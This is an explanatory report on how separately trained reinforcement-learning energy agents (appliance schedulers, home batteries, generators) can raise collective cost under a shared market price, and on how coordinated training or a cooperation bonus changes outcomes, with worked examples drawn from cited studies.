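# Why separately trained energy agents can raise collective cost, and what coordinated training changes

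## How one market price ties separately trained agents together

An energy agent is a program that decides when a device uses, stores or sells electricity. It may choose when a dishwasher runs, how fast a car charges, or the price at which a power station offers electricity in an auction. Researchers often build such agents with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. This score is usually the bill or profit of the one household or firm the agent works for.

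The total amount that agents buy and sell in a given hour determines the market price for everyone trading in that hour. A car that starts charging in a cheap hour therefore slightly raises the price for every other buyer, while its owner pays almost none of the added cost. When thousands of agents each train only on their own bill, these effects can push the collective cost well above what a single planner could achieve with the same devices.

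"Collective cost" has two meanings. The group bill is what the agents in a group pay for electricity, plus any inconvenience cost that a study counts, such as having to run a dishwasher at three in the morning. The generation cost is the value of the fuel and other resources used to produce the electricity. It excludes payments between market participants, because one party's payment is another party's income. Coordinating a group of buyers can lower their bill while raising the generation cost.

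### Ranked offers and a single price

In a wholesale auction, generators offer quantities of electricity at stated prices. According to EFET's *Insight into Marginal Pricing in Wholesale*, an explainer from the European association of energy traders, the operator adds up the demand, ranks the supply offers from cheapest to most expensive (the merit order), and accepts them in that order until they cover the demand. In most of these auctions, the last accepted offer sets the price that every buyer pays and every accepted seller receives. This rule is called marginal pricing or pay-as-clear.

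*Strategic Data Center Load Shifting* (2025) gives the example of a zone with 1,000 megawatts of generators that offer power at zero and a 200-megawatt plant that offers it at 25 dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh). If buyers want 900 MWh in an hour, the price is zero. If they want 1,100 MWh, the more expensive plant must also run, and buyers pay 25 dollars for every MWh, including the 1,000 that cost nothing to produce. According to the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, the last accepted offer in Europe often comes from a gas-fired plant. Because that offer sets the price, swings in the gas price were the main cause of the record electricity prices of summer 2022.

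Brock, Gadipudi and colleagues (2026) describe the same procedure mathematically in *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets*. Let C(Q) be the least total cost of producing a quantity Q with the available generators. Calling on them in merit order achieves this cost, and the market price is the derivative C′(Q), the cost of producing one more unit. For a standard test model of a transmission system, they plot the price against net demand, which is consumption minus wind and solar output. The price is zero while renewable output exceeds consumption. It jumps to about 20 dollars per MWh when the first fossil plant has to start, then climbs gradually to about 35.

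Europex's *Marginal Pricing Works* (2026) defends this system by arguing that it yields least-cost dispatch. Europex has a stake in the system because it represents the exchanges that run the auctions, but the claim follows mathematically as long as each generator offers its power at the cost of producing it. If a generator asks for more, the price may no longer reflect cost, and the auction rule itself does not prevent this.

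The wholesale price usually determines only part of what households pay for electricity. *Fundamentals of European Electricity Markets* (2021), published by the power exchange EPEX SPOT, divides the European retail price roughly equally among the power itself, network charges, and taxes and levies. On that division, doubling the wholesale price raises the retail price by about a third if the supplier passes on the full increase, and many suppliers smooth it further through their own formulas. Studies of household agents therefore tend to assume a tariff that changes hourly with total demand, which most households do not have.

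### Agents, rewards and equilibrium

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation at each step, chooses an action, and then gets a reward, a number that measures how well the step went. The agent's policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule that maps observations to actions. Training adjusts the network's parameters to increase the total reward over time.

*PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulates five electricity markets that follow this pattern. In one of them, 1,200 households with solar panels and batteries trade with their neighbours every 15 minutes. Each household's agent observes the household's battery charge, its surplus or shortage of electricity, and the public retail and export prices, but not the neighbours' batteries or bids. The agent chooses the price to ask or bid, and its reward is the household's profit for that 15-minute period.

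Later rewards commonly count for slightly less than earlier ones. In Brock and colleagues' work, agents run large grid batteries, and each hour's reward counts 0.999 times as much as the previous hour's. This gives the agents an effective horizon of about 1,000 hours, or six weeks, long enough for a battery to profit from storing energy now and selling it days later.

Pan and colleagues use independent learning. Each agent trains on its own observations and its own reward, and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Because those agents are learning too, a policy that earns a high reward early in training may earn a low one later, when the others have changed their policies. In coordinated training, the agents share a reward, some information or a learned estimate of value, even if each later acts alone. Developers commonly use a central critic, which estimates value from every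 agent's observations and actions during training, and drop it at deployment.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. *Market Power and Platform Design in Decentralized Electricity Trading* (Eschenbaum and Greber, 2026), a study of home batteries on a neighbourhood trading platform, tests whether trained agents are near one by freezing every agent except one, retraining that one for 350 more episodes, and measuring how far its cost falls. If the cost hardly falls for any of the agents, the population is close to an equilibrium, though not necessarily a good one.

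Answering that question requires a central benchmark, the cost that a single optimiser reaches when it controls every device. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) computes this benchmark with a general-purpose solver that picks start times for all households' appliances at once, then compares it with the result of separately trained agents. The solver minimises the group bill, defined as energy payments plus inconvenience, while the central planner in Brock and colleagues minimises fuel cost. A "gap to the optimum" would therefore measure different things in the two studies.

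### The part of the price effect that no agent counts

Suppose that agents buy a total quantity Q in some hour at a price p(Q), which rises with Q. Agent *i* buys qᵢ and pays qᵢ p(Q). If it buys slightly more, it pays the current price for the extra amount, and it also pays a higher price for everything that it was buying already. By the product rule, its own marginal cost is

p + qᵢp′

where p′ is the slope of the price curve, the rise in price for each extra unit of demand. The group together pays Q p(Q), so the group's marginal cost is

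p + Qp′.

Subtracting the agent's marginal cost from the group's leaves

(Q − qᵢ)p′

which is the rise in everybody else's bills. It is real money, and it appears nowhere in agent *i*'s reward.

In an invented example, the price is 50 dollars per MWh, total demand is 1,000 MWh, and each extra MWh of demand raises the price by 2 cents per MWh. An agent that already buys 1 MWh and wants a second faces a marginal cost of 50.02 dollars, while the marginal cost to the group is 70 dollars. The agent could ignore its own effect on the price without loss, but that effect adds about 20 dollars to the other buyers' bills, or about 40 per cent of the price of 1 MWh.

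Economists distinguish price-takers from strategic agents. A price-taker treats the price as given and responds to p alone. A strategic agent allows for its effect on its own bill or profit and responds to p + qᵢp′. For a household, the two responses are nearly the same. For the owner of a large battery fleet, qᵢp′ may be substantial, which gives the owner a reason to withhold, or use less of the fleet than would be efficient to keep a price favourable. Neither type responds to (Q − qᵢ)p′.

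*On the Efficiency of Nash Equilibria in Aggregative Charging Games* (Paccagnan, Parise and Lygeros, 2018) derives the same two conditions for a fleet of electric vehicles that choose when to charge. Vehicles that take the price as given settle on a schedule where no charging can move to a time with a lower p. In the schedule with the lowest total bill, no charging can move to a time with a lower p + Qp′. Q here includes the demand of everyone who cannot shift their use, such as households in the evening, because they pay the higher price too.

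Most energy agents decide when to use electricity but have little control over how much, so their choices depend on how hours compare. Price-takers with flexible load move it from expensive hours to cheap ones until the hours they use cost the same, and then they have no reason to move more. The group could still lower its bill if Qp′, the amount one more unit adds to the group's bill by raising the price, is larger in one of these hours than in another. Moving a unit out of the hour with the larger Qp′ saves more through the lower price there than it adds through the higher price in the other hour. If Qp′ is equal in all of these hours, ignoring it does no harm because it cancels out of the comparison.

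### Why the generation cost gives a different answer

Group bills count only the buyers' side of the market. When an extra unit of demand raises the price by p′, the buyers together pay Qp′ more for the Q units they were already buying, and the sellers together receive the same amount. These changes cancel when summed over all participants, leaving only the cost of producing the extra unit, which is p under marginal pricing with honest offers.

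Price-taking agents, which respond to p alone, minimise the total generation cost without coordination, but they do not minimise their own joint bill. They shift load until prices are equal across the hours they use. Since each price is the marginal generation cost, this makes the marginal cost equal across those hours, which is when the total generation cost is lowest. This argument assumes that costs rise smoothly with output, and it leaves out pollution, congested lines and the expense of starting up a plant.

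Brock and colleagues give this result a sharper form for prices that rise in a straight line with slope b. They prove that agents who each follow the gradient of their own profit are, taken together, climbing a single shared function. Expressed as a cost to minimise, that function is

C(Q) + (b/2) × (q₁² + q₂² + … ),

summed over the hours. Its first part is the generation cost. The second is a penalty on large individual positions, and it comes from each agent's concern for its own price effect. If many owners divide the same total purchase equally among them, the sum of squares shrinks in proportion to their number, and the outcome approaches the one that a planner would choose to minimise fuel cost. In this model self-interest does no damage to generation cost as long as each agent is small.

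Eschenbaum and Greber rely on the same cancellation. On their platform, prosumers (households or firms that both consume and produce electricity) pay one another at internal prices. These payments sum to zero across the players and the platform, so the two economists measure welfare by what the community pays the outside grid. The grid sells to the community at a fixed 30 cents per kilowatt-hour and buys from it at a fixed 5 cents. The community's payment therefore reflects the true resource cost only to the extent that these two regulated tariffs reflect the cost of generation, and neither tariff varies by hour.

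### Homes that choose between two periods

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou described two roads between the same two places, one slow and wide, the other fast until it fills up. The following adaptation to electricity, including its arithmetic, is original to this report.

Each of N homes must use one unit of electricity, which it can split in any way between periods A and B. When the homes together use X units in period A, each of those units costs X/N, so the price rises from 0 when no home uses period A to 1 when every home uses only period A. The price in period B is always 1 per unit.

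Consider a home that puts a share *a* of its unit into period A. It pays aX/N there and 1 − a in period B. Raising *a* slightly costs it X/N + a/N in period A and saves it 1 in period B, so it stops where

X/N + a/N = 1.

Because all the homes are alike, X = Na, and the condition becomes a + a/N = 1. In equilibrium, each home therefore puts N/(N+1) of its load into period A. That share is one half with a single home and ten elevenths with ten. As the number of homes grows without limit, the share approaches the whole load and the price in period A approaches 1, which is no cheaper than period B.

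The group bill per home is a² + (1 − a). If the price in each period equals the marginal generation cost, producing X units in period A costs the area under the price line, X²/(2N), or a²/2 per home. Adding period B's cost of 1 − a per home gives a total generation cost of a²/2 + (1 − a) per home.

| Number of homes | Share of load in period A | Group bill per home | Generation cost per home |
|---|---|---|---|
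| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.778 | 0.556 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.917 | 0.504 |
| Without limit | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The row for one home is also the central benchmark for bills. A single home that makes up the entire market bears its full effect on the price, so it leaves half the load in the dearer period to keep the other period cheap. A coordinator told to minimise the joint bill of many homes would do the same. As the market splits into more homes, each bears less of its own effect on the price, and the bill rises from 0.75 to 1 while the generation cost falls from 0.625 to 0.5.

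If someone coordinates a very large number of homes, the average bill falls by 0.25, from 1 to 0.75, while the profit of period A's generators falls by 0.375 per home, from 0.5 to 0.125. The difference of 0.125 is the extra cost of generating electricity in period B that period A could have supplied for less. The same change in behaviour lowers bills by 25 per cent and raises generation cost by 25 per cent, so a study that reported only one of these would show either an improvement or a deterioration, depending on which it chose.

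Game theorists summarise such gaps by the price of anarchy, which is the cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest cost that any set of actions could achieve. A value of 1 means that self-interest adds no cost. In this example, the price of anarchy measured by bills rises from 1 with one home towards 4/3 as the number of homes grows, but measured by generation cost it falls from 1.25 towards 1.

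### Which price curves open a gap

The 4/3 ratio also arises beyond toy examples. Paccagnan and colleagues simulated vehicles that could charge at a constant price from 5 p.m. to 1 a.m. or at a price proportional to demand from 2 a.m. to 10 a.m. This is the two-period choice spread over a night. As the number of vehicles grew, the total bill at equilibrium settled at 1.33 times the lowest possible bill, the worst ratio that straight-line prices with non-negative intercepts can produce in a large population. Adding other consumers' ordinary evening demand lowered the ratio, while giving the vehicles different charging needs made little difference.

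Other results show that the same kind of game can become efficient as more agents take part. *Price of anarchy in electric vehicle charging control games* (Deori, Margellos and Prandini, 2016) assumes that the price in each period is proportional to total demand, with a slope that may vary between periods. The game then has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and its total bill approaches the cooperative optimum as the number of vehicles grows. Paccagnan and colleagues extend this to any price of the form αQᵏ, provided α and k are the same in every hour. For any other single price curve, they show how to construct a case in which some inefficiency persists however many vehicles take part.

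More agents make the gap in bills vanish in one model and widen to a third in another because the price curves have different shapes. If the price is αQᵏ, the total bill is αQᵏ⁺¹, and the generation cost, which is the area under the price curve, is αQᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1). The bill is then always k + 1 times the generation cost, so a schedule that minimises one minimises the other. Price-takers minimise the generation cost, and so minimise the bill without aiming to. In the two-period example, the bill is twice the generation cost in period A but equal to it in period B, so minimising the generation cost does not minimise the bill.

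Actual merit orders are closer to a staircase than to either formula. *Strategic Data Center Load Shifting* works through a case with two zones, each with 800 MWh of ordinary demand. Zone A has the generators described earlier, 1,000 megawatts at zero and 200 at 25 dollars per MWh. Zone B has a plant that produces at 40 dollars. A large flexible buyer, such as a firm with data centres in both zones, starts with an additional 400 MWh of load in zone A. A price-taker would leave it there because power is cheaper, but this buyer moves 200 MWh to zone B. The 25-dollar plant is no longer needed, so the price in zone A drops to zero and the buyer's total bill falls from 10,000 dollars to 8,000. Total generation cost rises from 37,000 dollars to 40,000, because the 40-dollar plant now supplies the 200 MWh that the 25-dollar plant supplied before.

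The move lowers buyers' total bills by 22,000 dollars. Of that, 20,000 is saved on the 800 MWh of ordinary demand in zone A, which now costs nothing. No buyer is worse off. The owners of the zero-cost generators lose their entire profit of 25,000 dollars, of which 3,000 pays for the wasted fuel.

A smaller shift has no such effect. Moving 100 MWh would leave the 25-dollar plant running and both prices unchanged, so the buyer's payments and the generation cost would each rise by 1,500 dollars. *Strategic Spatial Load Shifting and Market Efficiency* (2026) proves more generally that minimising a flexible buyer's payments is equivalent to minimising the generation cost, as long as the shifts open to that buyer are too small to change which generators are marginal or which transmission lines are full. The two measures begin to conflict when a buyer, or a group of buyers acting as one, can move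 the market from one price step to another. Coordinated training of many small agents could create such a group.

### Whether training reveals the price effect

How an agent behaves in such a market depends partly on its size and partly on how its developers trained it. The simplest training method is to replay recorded prices. *A Decision-Focused Predict-then-Bid Framework for Strategic Energy Storage* (2025) notes that past prices can be used to simulate a storage unit too small to affect the price, but not one that moves it, because the record doesn't show what the price would have been with that unit in the market. An agent trained on recorded prices therefore learns to act as a price-taker, whatever its size. An agent learns how it affects prices only if they respond to its actions during training.

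Eschenbaum and Greber use this fact as an experimental control. Their simulator makes the price a differentiable function of everyone's trades, so the update to an agent's network can include how its action changes the price and, through the price, its cost. Strategic mode includes this effect. Price-taking mode removes it with a "stop-gradient" operation, so the update treats the price as a constant even though it still changes from hour to hour. The networks and training settings are otherwise identical, so any difference in behaviour must come from whether the update accounts for the agent's own effect on the price.

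Staircase prices complicate this kind of training. On a flat step the slope p′ is zero, and at the edge of a step the price jumps, so the gradient gives no useful information about the price effect in either place. Brock and colleagues therefore replace the true cost curve with smooth approximations. Agents that learn by trial and error can in principle discover a jump by crossing it. But with many agents in the market, one agent's effect on the price becomes indistinguishable from the variation the others cause, so a small agent will probably end up as a price-taker even in a responsive simulator.

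*Decarbonising price formation* (2026) examined individual batteries in the British balancing market, where the system operator buys last-minute adjustments. It concludes that no single battery can influence the price, but the fleet as a whole now routinely helps set it. By 2025, accepted battery actions were about £9 to £10 per MWh more favourable than the next non-battery alternatives. Any one owner in such a market can safely train an agent on recorded prices. But if every owner does so, the agents learn from prices that predate their combined response, and the price differences they expect to exploit may be gone by the time they act.

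Making prices respond in training corrects that mistake and turns a large price-taker into a strategic agent. However accurate the simulator is, though, the agent's reward still omits (Q − qᵢ)p′, the amount each extra unit of its demand adds to everyone else's costs.

### Wrong objective or missed outcome

Separately trained agents can end up far from a central benchmark because they are trained on the wrong objective. Each agent maximizes its own reward, and the population reaches a Nash equilibrium that is costly for the group. Better algorithms or longer training would bring the agents closer to that same equilibrium. Perera and colleagues show this with two households whose cheapest joint schedule is not an equilibrium, because the household that has to run its appliance at an inconvenient hour would save money by switching back. The remedy has to change the reward. A contribution reward,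 for instance, is based on how much each agent's own action changed the group's result, so it includes the effect on others that the original reward left out.

Agents can also fail to learn a policy that would serve their own objective better. The clearest case in Pan and colleagues is a local market in which a network operator pays battery owners to relieve an overloaded line. The operator pays each owner the price it bid, subject to a price floor. The trained agents all bid near the floor, because a slightly higher bid loses the sale to cheaper rivals. In two of the configurations tested, however, an owner who bid more than about 3.2 times the floor would earn more than at the floor, because the operator would still need some of its capacity. Training that proceeds in small steps does not find these higher bids.

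Pan and colleagues note that independent learners also miss gains that require many agents to change together. Their market for reserve capacity is an extreme example. The most that any one generator could gain by raising its reserve bid alone was 0.08 million pounds a day. If all 66 generators raised their bids to 150 pounds per MWh, they would gain 9.05 million pounds a day between them, and the trained agents captured less than half of that. Judged by each generator's own reward, this is hardly a failure of learning, because there was almost nothing for a single agent to learn. This is the omitted price effect again, this time among sellers. The joint outcome is better for the generators because buyers pay millions more for the same reserves, so few people outside the generating companies would want training to find it.

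A researcher can often tell the two failures apart by retraining one agent while the others stay fixed. If the agent finds a clearly better policy for itself, its learning was incomplete. If no agent can, and the central benchmark's cost is still much lower, the problem lies in the rewards. This test can mislead when a market has several equilibria. Perera and colleagues analyse a repeated version of their scheduling game in which two households can either take turns at the convenient hour or both insist on it every day. Both patterns are equilibria, but taking turns leaves both households better off. Two agents that have settled into insisting every day would pass the retraining test because neither can improve by changing alone, even though a better outcome was available under the same rewards.

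## Households scheduling appliances under a price that rises with demand

The game in which two households either take turns at the convenient hour or both insist on it simplifies a model by Perera and colleagues, in which each household has several appliances. Each appliance has a power rating, a running time, and an earliest, a preferred and a latest start time. It also has an inconvenience factor, which is the cost to the owner of each hour away from the preferred start time. One agent per household picks the day's start times, and the household's cost is its electricity bill plus the inconvenience.

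The price in each hour rises in steps with demand, following a merit-order curve that Perera and colleagues built from generators' bids to the Australian market operator on 396 days between July 2021 and July 2022. Total demand comes only from the modelled appliances, so six households make up the entire market.

Each agent sees the day's price table but not the other households' plans. It learns independently by policy gradient, which makes choices more likely when low costs follow them. Perera and colleagues computed the central benchmark exactly using MiniZinc, a language for describing optimisation problems.

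On the 130 days kept for testing, the highest daily cost with six separately trained agents was more than double the highest with the central benchmark. This compares each method's worst day, which may not be the same day, so it doesn't give the average gap.

In another study of household bills, self-interest raised costs far less. Jacquot, Beaude and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis and Implementation of a Hourly Billing Mechanism for Demand Response Management*, computed the Nash equilibrium directly, without any learning, for 30 Texan households that charged electric cars in January 2016. The price rose linearly with demand. With perfect forecasts of the households' other electricity use, charging at equilibrium cost 1,075 dollars for the month, 1.7 per cent more than the optimum of 1,057. When the households computed the equilibrium once a day from an imperfect forecast, the cost was 1,232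 dollars, so bad forecasts added much more to the cost than self-interest did. The cars could charge only in hours when their owners had actually charged them, which limited how far the cost of any schedule could exceed the optimum.

Some of the gap with six agents may therefore come from incomplete learning. The staircase price may also contribute, because it can penalize crowding more severely than a price that rises in a straight line. Perera and colleagues do not report the retraining test that would help separate the two causes. The agents also all see the same price table, which gives them a common reason to crowd into the same hours. *A fast and scalable algorithm for scheduling large numbers of devices* (He, Wallace and colleagues, 2018), the source of the appliance model, warns that uncoordinated responses to hourly prices can create new peaks at normally quiet times.

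### Two households and one price step

Perera and colleagues isolate the conflict of interest in an example with two identical households. Each has one appliance that draws 5 kilowatts for ten hours and prefers to start it in slot 2, early in the day. Electricity costs 5 dollars per kilowatt-hour (kWh) when total demand is at most 5 kilowatts, and 10 dollars for every kWh when demand is higher. Each hour that a household moves its start away from slot 2 costs it 30 dollars in inconvenience.

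If both households start in slot 2, each uses 50 kWh at 10 dollars per kWh and pays 500 dollars. A household that starts an hour later avoids the high price for one hour, which cuts its bill to 475 dollars, but inconvenience raises its total cost to 505 dollars. It therefore does better by not moving, although moving would save its neighbour 25 dollars. The household's own reward omits this price effect. If one household moves by the full ten hours, its cost including inconvenience is 550 dollars and its neighbour's is 250 dollars, for a total of 800 dollars, the lowest the pair can reach.

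Perera and colleagues count only the households' costs. The last two columns of the following table extend their example by treating the two price steps as offers from two generators, each offering at its true cost.

| Shift by one household | Its cost | Neighbour's cost | Households' total | Generation cost | Generation cost plus inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 750 | 750 |
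| 1 hour | 505 | 475 | 980 | 725 | 755 |
| 10 hours | 550 | 250 | 800 | 500 | 800 |

When both appliances run together, the cheap generator and the expensive one each supply 5 kilowatts. Generation costs 75 dollars an hour, or 750 dollars over ten hours. Splitting the load lowers the generation cost to 500 dollars but adds 300 dollars of inconvenience, so the combined cost rises by 50 dollars. The households still save 200 dollars after counting the inconvenience, because the cheap generator's profit falls by 250 dollars.

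The same conclusion holds for any inconvenience cost that creates a dilemma. The households face a dilemma only if an hour's shift costs between 25 and 50 dollars in inconvenience. Below 25, a household would move its appliance for its own benefit, and above 50, moving it would cost the pair more than it saved them. But an hour's shift saves only 25 dollars in generation, so throughout this range, moving the appliance costs more than it saves when the effect on generators is included. The dilemma in this example therefore concerns bills. It would extend to resources if the high price also reflected more than running costs, such as the cost of building another power station for the peak.

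Splitting the start times can save both households money. If the appliances may start as early as slot 0, one household could start there and the other in slot 10. The total is again 800 dollars, but the households pay 310 and 490, both less than the 500 each pays when they run together. The arrangement is unstable because each household could save 5 dollars for every hour it moved its start towards slot 2. To keep to the arrangement, each needs a reason to expect that cheating today will cost it something later.

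### Taking turns

Repetition can supply that reason. Perera and colleagues simplify the daily choice to two options, running an appliance at the preferred time or at another time. A household pays 0 if it has the preferred time to itself and 1 if it shares it. A household that moves away alone pays 1 + p, where p is the extra cost of moving compared with sharing the preferred time. If both move, they crowd the new time and each pays 2 + p. The choice is a dilemma only if p is between 0 and 1. In the dollar example, one unit is 250 dollars and p is 0.2.

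If the households know which day will be the last, neither will give way on that day. Neither then has a reason to give way on the day before, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation on every earlier day. Perera and colleagues therefore assume that the game has no fixed end and that each day's cost counts δ times as much as the previous day's, where δ is between 0 and 1. This δ can stand for impatience or for the chance that the game continues another day.

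Each household follows a rule that depends on what the other did the day before. Three of the eight possible rules matter here. One insists on the preferred time every day. Another starts at the preferred time and from then on copies the other household's last choice. The third starts away and then copies. When two copying households start differently, they alternate. The one that starts away pays 1 + p on the first day, nothing on the second, 1 + p on the third, and so on, which adds up to

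(1 + p)(1 + δ² + δ⁴ + …) = (1 + p)/(1 − δ²).

Paying 1 every day adds up to 1/(1 − δ). Turn-taking is cheaper for this household when

p < δ.

This is because going first costs the household an extra p on the first day and saves it 1 on the second, which it discounts to δ.

The condition means only that turn-taking can last once it has begun, because insisting every day is also an equilibrium. To see which is more likely, Perera and colleagues simulated two large populations whose members gradually switched to rules that did better than average. They set p to 0.5 and started from 1,000 random mixtures of the three rules. With δ at 0.51, most runs ended with everyone insisting. With δ at 0.95, more of them ended in turn-taking.

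Their cost formulas help explain the difference. At a δ of 0.51, the household that goes first pays a weighted average of 0.99 a day, barely less than the 1 it pays by insisting, while the other pays 0.51. At 0.95, they pay 0.77 and 0.73, so both have a substantial reason to alternate. Perera and colleagues consider values near 1 unrealistic because they imply almost unlimited patience. That seems too pessimistic when turns last a day, since few people care only half as much about tomorrow's electricity bill as about today's. A low δ is more plausible if it represents a high chance that the arrangement will soon end.

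The turn-taking rules in these simulations are available from the start, but learning agents have to discover them, which can be much harder. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, had groups of two to ten independent learners compete repeatedly for a single prize. A lone winner received all of it, several winners got a small fixed share each, and nobody got anything if everyone arrived together. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation.

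By the study's main measure, the trained agents took turns winning the prize less regularly than agents that acted at random, at every group size tested. Ten learners that could observe who won the previous round coordinated about as well as a group in which two agents alternated perfectly and the other eight never won. Random play was equivalent to slightly more than three agents alternating perfectly. Ordinary fairness scores still often exceeded 0.9 because they add up winnings over the whole run and ignore their order. Papadopoulos and colleagues do not extend the result to more sophisticated learners, though a neural-network version did no better in a group of three.

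### A bonus computed from public prices

Changing the tariff can improve the outcome. Jacquot and colleagues cite an earlier scheme that bills by the day instead of the hour and makes the equilibrium optimal, although they favour hourly billing partly because it is fairer. Perera and colleagues keep the tariff but, during training, give an agent a bonus when it appears to have taken part in mutual cooperation. The bonus is used only in training and isn't deducted from anyone's bill.

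The agent needs to know its own appliances and two public facts, total demand and the resulting prices. It computes the bonus as follows:

1. At the end of an episode, which lasts two days in the experiments, the agent works out the schedule that would have been cheapest for it on each day, given what everyone else used.
2. It subtracts the cost of that schedule from the cost of the one it chose, and adds up the differences. The sum is its cost of cooperating.
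3. It checks that this sum is positive, that its own cost and the price others faced were both below their recent averages, and that its own average cost has fallen since an earlier point in training.
4. If every check succeeds, the bonus is Ω times the cost of cooperating, divided by the agent's cost for the episode, where Ω is a large constant. The agent then trains on a weighted combination, with 1 per cent of the weight on its real cost and 99 per cent on the bonus.

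At the prices in the dollar example, an agent that alternates pays 550 dollars on one day and 250 on the next. Insisting on the first day would have cost it 500, so cooperating costs it 50 dollars. In the smallest experiment Ω was 1,500, which would give a bonus here of 1,500 × 50/800, or about 94. If the other checks succeed, the agent trains as though the two days had cost it −85 dollars. If both households had insisted, it would have trained on a cost of 1,000 dollars.

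An agent that keeps giving way to a neighbour who never reciprocates pays 1,100 dollars over the two days. Its cost doesn't fall, so it earns no bonus. But the checks are indirect evidence of cooperation, because prices can also drop below their average when generators bid less. The size of the bonus depends on how much the agent gave up, whereas a contribution reward would depend on how much the group gained.

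Perera and colleagues first added the bonus to the two-household game, with Ω set to 100. The simulated populations then settled into turn-taking at δ = 0.51 as well as at δ = 0.95. At δ = 0.51 the bonus is worth 49 units, while the real costs of taking turns are below 1, so its strong effect is unsurprising. Insisting every day is still an equilibrium, but the populations became much less likely to reach it.

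They report that agents can cut their costs by about 25 per cent when p is 0.5. A household that takes turns pays 1.5 on one day and nothing on the next, an average of 0.75 instead of 1. These figures exclude what a household pays even when it has the preferred time to itself. In the dollar example, p is 0.5 if inconvenience costs 37.50 dollars an hour. Turn-taking then lowers a household's average daily cost from 500 dollars to 437.50, a saving of 12.5 per cent, but raises the pair's total generation and inconvenience cost from 750 dollars a day to 875.

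Perera and colleagues tested the bonus in only two small experiments with agents that learn from experience. In the first, two agents had one appliance each, and costs dropped as they began to alternate. In the second, two agents had two appliances each. This setup had two equilibria, and agents trained on their own costs tended towards the worse one. With the bonus, they found the better one more often, but the paper does not give a success rate. It also does not test the bonus with six agents, the group whose highest cost was double the benchmark's.

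One obstacle to scheduling is that the number of possible schedules grows exponentially with the number of appliances. If each appliance has 24 possible start times, two appliances allow 576 schedules and five allow almost 8 million. But scheduling at scale does not require learning, since the distributed algorithm that He and colleagues developed minimised cost and discomfort for 10,000 households in a second. Perera and colleagues argue for learning agents because adoption can be voluntary. A household could use the bonus without revealing its preferences or waiting for others to join.

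### Households that do not adopt

To study partial adoption, Perera and colleagues gave the bonus to only one population in the two-household game. Both populations had lower costs than when neither had the bonus. At low values of δ, the non-adopters benefited more because the adopters were more likely to take the first turn away. With p at 0.5 and δ at 0.51, the household that takes the first turn away saves less than 1 per cent compared with insisting, while the other saves 49 per cent. With δ at 0.95, they save 23 and 27 per cent respectively.

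Going first is worthwhile only if δ is greater than p, although Perera and colleagues describe the scheme as free of regret. When both populations have the bonus, they take turns even at very low values of δ. When δ is 0.2, the household that goes first has a weighted average cost of 1.25, more than the 1 it would pay by insisting, and the other pays 0.25. The average across the two is still 0.75, so it does not show the first household's loss. In that case, training with the bonus has led one agent to act against its owner's interest, although each household is equally likely to end up in either role.

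The non-adopters in this game are mild free-riders. Once turn-taking begins, they also give up the preferred time every second day, because an adopter that copies them would otherwise go back to insisting on it. In a neighbourhood with hundreds of households, an agent that sees only total demand could not tell who had failed to give up their preferred time, so a household could keep its own every day and still get the lower prices that result when others shift their use. We can't tell from a two-player game whether cooperation would survive such free-riding.

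Consumers can save a great deal when someone else shifts load. *Strategic Spatial Load Shifting and Market Efficiency* includes a year-long simulation of a firm that can shift up to half of its load at each of four sites on a test grid. When the firm minimised its own bill, it saved 30.6 million dollars, and consumers who changed nothing saved 23.0 million. Generation cost fell by only 4.2 million dollars, so most of these savings were transfers, including 20.1 million dollars of lost generator profit. When a planner moved the same load to minimise generation cost, those consumers saved only 3.4 million dollars.

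That firm used about a fifth of all the electricity and kept more than half of the buyers' total savings, so it had a strong reason to act alone. A household with one dishwasher to reschedule has almost no reason to do so, and the larger the population, the more households can gain by leaving others to shift their use.

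## Home batteries that respond to the same price

A home battery can shift several kilowatt-hours of electricity use a day without delaying household chores. Its owner charges it when electricity is cheap and uses or sells the energy when electricity is expensive. The owner gains only if the difference between the two prices covers the energy lost in storage and the wear on the battery. When many owners follow the same plan, their charging raises the low price and their discharging lowers the high one, so a plan that would make money for one owner acting alone can lose money for all of them.

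### One schedule for 1,200 batteries

Pan and colleagues measured this effect in the neighbourhood market of PowerMarketJax, a simulator they released in September 2026. It runs the market and the training on a graphics processor, so it can simulate 1,024 copies of a 1,200-home neighbourhood at once. The simulator's other four markets involve generators and sellers of local flexibility. In the day-ahead auction, the generators learned to bid above cost.

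The neighbourhood's electricity use and solar surplus come from the 2024 meter readings of 1,200 Belgian households. Each simulated home has an 11 kWh battery that returns 85 per cent of the energy put into it. Each home's agent names a price every 15 minutes and also chooses how fast to charge or discharge the battery. The auction works like a wholesale one, except that buyers also name prices. It matches the cheapest sellers with the highest-bidding buyers until the next buyer offers less than the next seller asks. The outside grid buys any remaining surplus at 7.3 cents per kWh and supplies any remaining demand at 33.3 cents.

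Under truthful bidding, sellers ask for the 7.3 cents they could get from the grid, and buyers offer the 33.3 cents they would otherwise pay. The auction rules then allow only two prices, 7.3 cents when the neighbourhood has a surplus and 33.3 cents when it has a shortage. If enough batteries charge at midday, they can turn a surplus into a shortage and raise the price from 7.3 to 33.3 cents.

Pan and colleagues tested a fixed schedule that charges home batteries from 11:00 to 15:00 and discharges them from 18:00 to 22:00. If only one home follows it, that home gains about €1.13 a day compared with a neighbourhood in which every battery is idle. The gain shrinks as more homes join and becomes a loss at around 210 to 240 homes, which is at most a fifth of the neighbourhood. If all 1,200 homes follow the schedule, the average daily cost per household roughly doubles, from €1.20 with idle batteries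 to €2.45.

Homes with idle batteries benefit when other homes follow the schedule, because they can sell their midday surplus for more and buy evening electricity for less. When 600 homes follow it, each idle home gains €0.57 a day. An owner deciding whether to join should therefore compare joining with staying idle while others follow the schedule. By that comparison, joining stops paying before 210 homes take part.

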